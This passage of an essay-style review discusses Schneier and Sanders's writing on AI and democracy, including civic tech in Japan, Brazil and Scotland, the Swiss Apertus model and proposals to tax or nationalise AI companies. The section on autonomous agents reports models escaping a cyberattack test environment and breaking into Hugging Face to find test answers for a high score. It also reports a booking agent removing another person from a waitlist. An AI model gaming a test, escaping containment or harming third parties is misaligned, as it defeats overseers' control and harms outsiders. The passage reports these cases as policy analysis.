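Anno decides which proposals to accept, and he knows that the people who use the tools are not a representative sample. He uses the tools to find views he might have missed, not to count votes. Before the February election, Team Mirai collected more than 6,000 suggestions and 38,000 questions. The major parties promised to cut the sales tax, the biggest issue of the campaign, but Team Mirai stuck to its position of keeping the tax and helping families through a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. That may have been sound policy, but it makes it hard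 to tell what difference the public's input made.

The other tools are easier to judge. One gives volunteers points for putting up posters or reposting the party's messages, and recorded about 100,000 actions a day shortly before the election. Another, called Gikai, explains bills before the Diet and drew 440,000 views in its first two days. Anno says the Liberal Democratic Party, which dominates Japanese politics, has agreed to use Gikai and a tool for tracking political money. This is perhaps the best sign that the software is useful, because a rival party has no reason to give Team Mirai publicity.

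The election results do not show that the tools won Team Mirai its votes. The party also offered young, urban voters an alternative to the usual contest between left and right, and it did nearly twice as well among unaffiliated voters as in the electorate as a whole. Schneier and Sanders do not compare people who used the tools with similar people who did not. They cite one outside assessment, in which an institute at Waseda University rated the party's 2025 manifesto the best of any party's on criteria such as clarity and civic participation. That rating is weak evidence of what the software added.

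It is also unclear how long the tools will last. Anno visited Taiwan and concluded that Join, the government's consultation platform, had shrunk after Audrey Tang, the digital minister who built it, left office. He wants his own tools to work without a charismatic leader, but as of January 2026 he was both head of the party and lead engineer on some of its software.

### Brazil and Scotland

Schneier and Sanders's book includes a case study of Rosie, a program that volunteers in Brazil built in 2016 to search the expense claims of members of Congress for suspicious items. People checked these items before Rosie posted them on Twitter. The federal authorities did not prosecute, and in 80 percent of cases they did not respond, but public embarrassment led some politicians to repay money. In May 2026 Schneier and Sanders reported that the project was dormant. Its code had received no substantive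 update for about six years, so it had stalled well before the book came out. They described a large part of civic technology as "a graveyard" and said that projects most often ended because they ran out of money.

Open Knowledge Brasil, the non-profit that took over Rosie, now runs Querido Diário, a database of official gazettes from 469 municipalities where a third of Brazilians live. Floods in the state of Rio Grande do Sul killed at least 160 people in 2024, and journalists at The Intercept used the database to show that the company maintaining the state's flood defences had hired the chief inspector responsible for assessing its work. This is a concrete result, though it seems to owe more to having the documents in one place than to AI. The organisation has shrunk from 15 staff to 8, all part-time. AI coding tools help the small team maintain its software, but Schneier and Sanders admit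 that these tools will not replace the lost income.

The Scottish government is funding Comhairle, an open-source platform for public consultations that the company CrownShy is developing. Schneier and Sanders describe two of its chatbots. The first answers participants' questions from approved material. The second interviews participants and drafts statements of their views, which other participants can read and respond to once the interviewee approves them. Comhairle comes closer than Team Mirai's interviewer to the politics Eubanks wants, because participants also respond to each other. In April 2026, CrownShy used money from Google's philanthropic arm to begin consulting more than 1,000 residents of South Staffordshire, in England, on their council's housing plan. Schneier and Sanders show an example of the output but do not report whether the council changed anything.

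The case studies partly address the reviewer's complaint. Schneier and Sanders now report how many people use the tools and which projects failed, but they still have little evidence of what the tools achieve.

### The seven principles

Chapter 41 of the book sets out seven principles for AI that helps democracy. Eubanks expected many readers to sympathise with them. The reviewer in *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* objected to every one:

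| AI should be | The reviewer's objection |
|---|---|
| Broadly capable | Companies are already trying to make AI that can do everything. |
| Widely available | It arguably is already, yet 26 million Americans lack high-speed broadband. "Universally" would mean more. |
| Transparent | Even engineers cannot explain what the systems do, and the book does not specify which code and data to open. |
| Meaningfully responsive | "Meaningfully" weakens the demand. |
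| Actively debiased | The book does not define "actively". |
| Reasonably secure | "Reasonably" weakens the demand. |
| Non-exploitative | Companies have already trained on other people's work, and pay billion-dollar settlements without much of a fight. |

A security technologist has good reason to write "reasonably secure", because no system is perfectly secure. Broad capability is also difficult for public AI, which Schneier and Sanders have admitted might lag behind private models. The developers of Apertus, the Swiss public model, trained it only on data they had checked for permission, so a public developer can follow the principle against exploitation even if companies have not. The objection to transparency is harder to rebut, because open training data shows what went into a model but does not explain why it gave a particular answer.

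*Rewiring Democracy Offers a Nuanced Examination of AI's Impact*, a favorable review, called the book's remedies "more aspirational than achievable". One of them is to overturn *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that freed corporations to spend money on elections. The reviewer also doubted that Congress would pass a law as comprehensive as the European Union's AI Act. In their chapter on public AI, Schneier and Sanders concede that Congress appears too gridlocked to act, but they say that companies can let the public help steer their models, industry associations can set standards, and states and cities can build AI themselves.

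In an August 2026 essay reprinted in *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier and Sanders went further. They argued that the main problems with AI lie in the political and economic system around it, and called for higher taxes on profits, stronger antitrust enforcement and making companies pay their own environmental costs. They may be right, but these broader demands make their programme even harder to carry out.

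### Autonomous agents

*Rewiring Democracy (But Not Too Much)*, a Substack review from October 2025, makes the opposite complaint, that the book is too cautious. The reviewer thought that many of the examples could have appeared five years earlier and that Schneier and Sanders, by carefully avoiding speculation, missed changes already under way, such as the development of agents, AI systems that can act on their own for hours. In large enough numbers, agents could overwhelm public institutions even if each did what its owner wanted. The reviewer also wanted more about deepfakes and about cyberattacks on elections, a surprising gap given that Schneier is a security expert. The review also says that the book mentions the concentration of power only in passing, which seems unfair because Schneier and Sanders return to it repeatedly.

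The more basic dispute is about control. Schneier and Sanders write that AIs "don't have agency, beyond that with which we choose to endow them", and conclude that regulators should focus on the choices of people and organisations. The reviewer thought people might give AI powers they could not take back. An army that relies on AI for speed cannot switch it off while its enemies keep theirs running, and programmers may need AI to edit code that AI wrote. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, takes up the subject the reviewer found missing from the book. It examines how agents could help or harm democratic values once they can perform almost any task that people now do with digital technology.

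In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off their safety filters and cut off their internet access. The models got out of the test environment anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Schneier, they were looking for the test answers in order to get a high score. Hugging Face came to the same conclusion in its timeline of the attack, which Schneier quotes at length. The company recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Activity at that pace makes the Substack reviewer's worry about the quantity and speed of agents look reasonable.

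Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan compare such systems to genies, which grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. They think this will always be possible, because nobody can spell out everything a request leaves unsaid. They propose a "Genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. They also suggest that when an AI goes against the reasonable meaning of an instruction, the misbehaviour is the AI's, not the user's.

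This is hard to reconcile with the book if "choose" means that people know what they are handing over. The book's claim is easier to defend as a claim about responsibility. OpenAI chose to run the test and turn off the filters, and Schneier asked why the government was not charging the company under the main American law against hacking. A law aimed at companies' choices could cover this case, though perhaps only after the damage was done.

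Schneier has become less hopeful about regulation. In 2025 he and Sanders wanted rules that would meaningfully constrain AI developers. After the break-in he said it was futile to rely on export controls, kill switches, restrictions on who may use a model or pauses in research, because anyone can download models only a few months behind the best. He expected the industry's money to make national regulation ineffective and thought global regulation was close to impossible, so he wanted defenders to have the most capable models. A public model could also misinterpret its instructions, so public ownership would not remove the problem.

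Schneier's newsletter also describes a more ordinary case, in which an Australian used an AI agent to book gym classes. When he was fourth on a waiting list, he asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed another person from the list, which made him third. A political proxy that could act for its owner might treat other citizens the same way.

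## Public AI in 2026, from the Swiss model to nationalisation

Schneier and Sanders had argued for public AI for more than two years before public institutions built a large model that came close to what they wanted. Swiss researchers released the model, Apertus (Latin for "open"), in September 2025, a month before *Rewiring Democracy* came out. The pair have cited it ever since as evidence that a government can build AI without a technology company.

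### Apertus

Two public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), describes two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from text in 1,811 languages. About 40 percent of the text was not in English. Training the larger version used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia processors in Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano that runs on hydropower. The main training run took about 6 million processor-hours.

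Schneier and Sanders worked out the cost of Apertus with Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders. Including experiments, it took perhaps 10 million hours of computing, which would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. That leaves out the pay of about 20 researchers who worked on Apertus for six months and some 80 others who contributed less. The team did not pay commercial rates, because Switzerland already owned Alps and had granted the Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind Apertus, 10 million hours a year on it. In 2023 Schneier and Sanders thought a government could build public AI using private data centres, but Switzerland, their best example, used its own.

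The team used openly available web text and obeyed robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that automated crawlers should not visit. Many sites have added restrictions recently, so the team applied the restrictions in place in January 2025 to copies of the web from earlier years. This removed more than 2.5 million documents. The researchers also left some tokens out of the calculation that the model learns from, which makes it hard for the model to memorise a passage word for word. Even when a text had appeared 128 times in training, the model showed little ability to reproduce it.

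In two later essays, one of them *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders are too generous in describing the training data as licensed. A site that has not blocked crawlers has not granted a licence, although the team did filter the smaller datasets used in the last stages of training by their licence terms. In February 2026 the pair had been more careful, noting that the project seemed to have no plans to pay the people whose work it used and warning that public developers could fall behind companies that now buy some of their data.

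Anyone may download Apertus, change it and sell products based on it, but it is weaker than corporate models of the same size. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the larger version with OLMo 2, an equally open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, and with models from Meta and Alibaba, which release the finished models but not the training data. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) |
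|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| General knowledge, many languages | 62.7 | 61.3 | 77.8 | 77.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Common sense | 78.1 | 86.0 | 70.1 | 68.8 |

The Swiss team had not yet used the kind of reinforcement learning that improves mathematics and coding, which explains part of that gap. The results of the team's own test about Switzerland are harder to explain. Before the final stages of training, the larger Apertus scored 60 percent, well behind Qwen's 73 and slightly behind the smaller Apertus.

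Companies have since released much stronger models than any in the table. Schneier and Sanders put Apertus close to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and noted that GPT-5 scored above 92 percent on general knowledge. They still thought people might prefer Apertus's answer to GPT-5's about a third of the time, because in one analysis the model with a 20 percent higher knowledge score was preferred only 67 percent of the time. That analysis seems to compare pairs of models rather than individual answers, so it is a weak basis for the estimate. Chat preferences also don't measure how well models do the long tasks that people now give to AI agents.

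The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. Public AI, the service that offers Apertus internationally, announced in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) that the model can now read images, reason before it answers and take in four times as much text at once. It also said Apertus 2 should follow in "months, not years". In September, Ibrahim reported in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (2026) that Apertus had passed four million downloads, but found that weaknesses on key tasks still limited how well it could compete.

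### A baseline for companies

Schneier and Sanders want a public option to set a baseline for companies. They admit that Apertus does not seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but they rate it far above them on transparency, sustainability and compliance with European law. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* supports their view on transparency. It gives Apertus 89 points out of 100, tied for the highest score, and some OpenAI and xAI models 6. But the two models tied with Apertus both come from the Allen Institute, which is not under public control, so a developer can be this open without being public.

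A public health insurance plan puts pressure on private insurers because it offers much the same product. Apertus users, by contrast, must accept a less capable model in return for more openness, and companies have won most customers without opening their training data. Schlag, of the Swiss team, said in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

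Apertus can set a baseline for users who need to know what they are running. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a company. Bajour, a news site in Basel, runs it on local machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians whose actions contradict their earlier statements. Governments could add many more such users by refusing to buy any model whose training data they cannot inspect. With Apertus in use, vendors could no longer reply that nobody can build a useful model from data that buyers can inspect. The pressure would come from a purchasing rule rather than consumers' choices, but Schneier and Sanders already want governments to turn away untrustworthy vendors.

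Ordinary users would still help, because developers learn from them. Anchisi (2026) reports in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that the Apertus team first got direct feedback from real-world use in September 2026, a year after the launch, when the Swiss company Proton added the model to its assistant Lumo. Until then, OpenAI and its rivals had an advantage in user feedback that Apertus's openness could not make up for.

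Somebody also has to pay for the computers that run public models. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit service that likens itself to a public library, lets people use Apertus for free. Amazon, the Swiss supercomputing centre and several national programmes donate the computing. The service plans to explore subscriptions and advertising to support itself later. Advertising would again raise Schneier's worry about paid recommendations from chatbots.

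### Public AI and sovereign AI

Many governments now say they want sovereign AI, meaning AI infrastructure located in or controlled from their own country. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders and Schneier warn against confusing sovereign AI with public AI. A government can pay a foreign company to build a data centre on its soil and get no say over the models that run there. They complain that technology companies use the term "sovereign AI" as a sales pitch, and that it means public investment "without guaranteeing public control".

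The Swiss AI Initiative, which built Apertus, itself calls the model a "Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI" on the project's website. A sovereign model can also be public, as long as the public controls it, but Apertus is weakest on control. Schneier's strict 2023 definition required political accountability, and he and Sanders found that the scientists had deliberately kept the project largely independent of Swiss political institutions.

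The team wrote a charter of eleven articles on matters such as privacy, personal autonomy and collective decision-making, and trained Apertus to follow it on controversial questions. It surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, whose average agreement with the principles was 97 percent. The sample was small, and people readily agree with broad principles. A version of Alibaba's Qwen then graded how well Apertus's answers followed the charter, so a Chinese company's model influenced what counted as Swiss values in practice. The Swiss AI Initiative plans to let more people take part in later revisions of the charter.

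Schneier and Sanders say a maximalist version of public AI would accept political oversight, as a public water agency does. But the scientists' independence has an advantage, because politicians who can steer a model can also misuse it.

Other public projects have found it hard to stay independent of companies. The developers of Singapore's SEA-LION trained the first versions from scratch, but the recent ones are largely adaptations of models from Google and Alibaba. The developers plan to base a coming release on Apertus. Joshua Tan, who leads product development at the Inference Utility, doubts that most countries have the capacity or the interest to build a large model alone. Sharing one would be cheaper, but voters would have to pay for a model that also serves foreigners.

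### Bernie Sanders's plan to own half the companies

Like Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Senator Bernie Sanders worries that a few billionaires will control AI, but he wants the public to own a large part of the existing companies. His bill of June 2026 would impose a one-off 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in stock. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, which his office valued at $7 trillion. The government would receive voting rights and as many board seats as the other owners, so that it could block harmful decisions. The public would share in the profits.

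Sanders and Schneier praised both aims and did not reject the plan outright, but they objected that a government that owned half of these companies would want them to make money. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the fund's stake would double too, and the fund's managers would promote chip sales as keenly as any private investor. The government might also relax regulations or suppress competition. They pointed to Norway, whose sovereign wealth fund owns substantial stakes in oil companies. In their view, those stakes have not made the companies greener, and dependence on oil has kept the government from acting on climate change. They suspected that AI billionaires were open to the bill because they expected favourable policies worth more than the stock they would give up.

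The Norwegian example does not separate the effects of owning shares from those of taxation very well, because Norway also taxes its oil industry heavily and would depend on oil even if the fund sold all its oil shares. Sanders and Schneier propose taxing the energy that data centres use, as Senator Elizabeth Warren has suggested, or the tokens that models process, and relying on a public option to influence how companies behave. A token tax would create some of the same dependence, since it brings in more money whenever people use more AI, however badly they use it. It is still safer than shares in one respect, because a new safety law that lowered investors' expectations of future profit would immediately cost a shareholding government money, but would cost a taxing government much less.

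Schneier and Sanders are less convincing on control. They compare the fund to American public pension funds, which put returns ahead of the public interest, but a pension fund rarely has half the seats on a company's board. A government with that many seats could stop a dangerous product directly, while a public option could only put pressure on the company by drawing customers away.

### Nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic

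In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if they failed in the financial markets. It would run their research like the national laboratories, under congressional supervision, and their computing like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strict rules on charges. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and researchers would earn civil-service pay.

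This is more consistent with their June argument than it looks. Bernie Sanders's fund would own shares in companies that still pursued profit, whereas a national laboratory has no share price, so the government would have much less reason to put revenue ahead of its users. But in June they also wrote that a public option was not meant to eliminate corporate AI or "to seize it as a public asset". In August they proposed nationalising two of the leading developers, although only after investors had given up on them, and with Google and others remaining as private competitors. The government would also regulate its own laboratories, which is a conflict of interest even without shares.

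The proposal depends on the companies failing. Schneier and Sanders think they may, because a leading model costs a great deal to train and loses its value within months. The best models also behave much alike, which keeps prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models only a few months behind. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, also doubted the companies' finances. They suggested that a slowdown could have more to do with how fast OpenAI and Anthropic were spending money than with any concern for safety. They urged Democrats in Congress to use existing laws instead of panicking.

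So far the evidence is against a collapse. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Expert forecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. At the end of November, Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, described Anthropic as going public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, although it had warned investors that it might release models whose behaviour it could not adequately verify. High revenue does not guarantee a profit, and a valuation can fall quickly, as SpaceX's did within weeks of its listing. But investors have not rejected Anthropic, so the condition that Schneier and Sanders set for nationalising it has not been met.

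If the companies failed, it is unclear how much the government would gain by taking them over. Schneier and Sanders say that the companies' value lies in their talented scientists and engineers, yet they would cut the pay of the highest-paid and let them leave. The free models that had helped ruin the companies would still be available to everyone. Congress would also have to find the money. It manages a research portfolio of about $200 billion, less than a third of the industry investment that Jacobin cited for 2026 in its own case for nationalising AI. Schneier and Sanders would save money by training fewer models and giving up the race for artificial general intelligence.

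Readers of Schneier's blog objected to the plan for different reasons. One, who signs as AL, called it a bailout that a government with a $1.9 trillion deficit could not afford, and expected private buyers to take over what was left. "Bailout" is a little unfair, since Schneier and Sanders do not want to rescue the shareholders, but taxpayers would have to cover the running costs. Clive Robinson thought the current administration would use the laboratories for "authoritarian control". Winter liked the idea in principle and thought other countries could carry it out, but saw no sign that the present American government would do anything for the common good.

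Robinson's objection is the hardest to answer. Nationalisation would leave people who distrust the government fewer private models to turn to, and would give the government control of models that many people already rely on. Schneier and Sanders count on democratic oversight to prevent abuse, but much of that oversight would come from Congress, which they described in their book as too gridlocked to act. Keeping politicians at a distance, as the Apertus team has done, would offer some protection, but it would also give up much of the democratic control that makes Schneier and Sanders want public AI.

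### The platform of November 2026

After the November 2026 midterm elections, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed an AI platform for the Democratic Party in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*. The party had gained ground but, in their view, had not presented a compelling plan for AI. They cited an October survey in which 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. Their platform would rein in the largest technology companies, build AI that serves everybody, and let people decide where it is used. They want Democrats in Congress to start legislating in January and the party to unite behind an AI agenda for the 2028 presidential campaign.

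The plank on big tech builds on a Guardian essay from earlier in the year, in which Schneier and Sanders argued that AI companies must pay for the harm they cause, including lost jobs and damage to journalism and education (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The platform starts with data centres, whose developers would have to match their electricity use with new clean energy and install storage to relieve the grid. Schneier and Sanders would also extend a Massachusetts policy that protects host communities from pollution and higher electricity prices.

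They recognise that a small town has little power to bargain with a company as rich as some countries. Under their proposal, Congress would therefore require states that accept federal energy and economic grants to make their cities sign binding, public agreements with data centre developers, with a minimum annual payment for every megawatt-hour consumed. Towns could not waive the payment to attract a developer, which would limit local control but also stop them from underbidding each other. They want the agreements to be enforceable because a developer in Britain secured more than £200 million in public guarantees and then backed away from a promise to use renewable energy.

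They want the rest of the platform to secure fair and universal access to AI and to protect workers and consumers from exploitative uses. They also ask Democrats to refuse campaign money from AI billionaires and to bar members of Congress from trading stocks.

Schneier sounded less hopeful in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), which he posted on his blog on 30 November. He repeated the case for taxes, breaking up monopolies and public AI, and added that companies should be liable for what their products do. But he thought some of this might require going outside the market system, and expected very little to happen "as long as money controls politics". The November elections were slightly more encouraging. AI companies and their supporters spent hundreds of millions of dollars, but Democrats who had campaigned against giveaways to tech billionaires won Senate seats in Ohio, Texas,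 Maine and Michigan. However, Donald Trump, whom Schneier and Sanders accuse of siding with the industry, can veto the Democrats' bills until January 2029.
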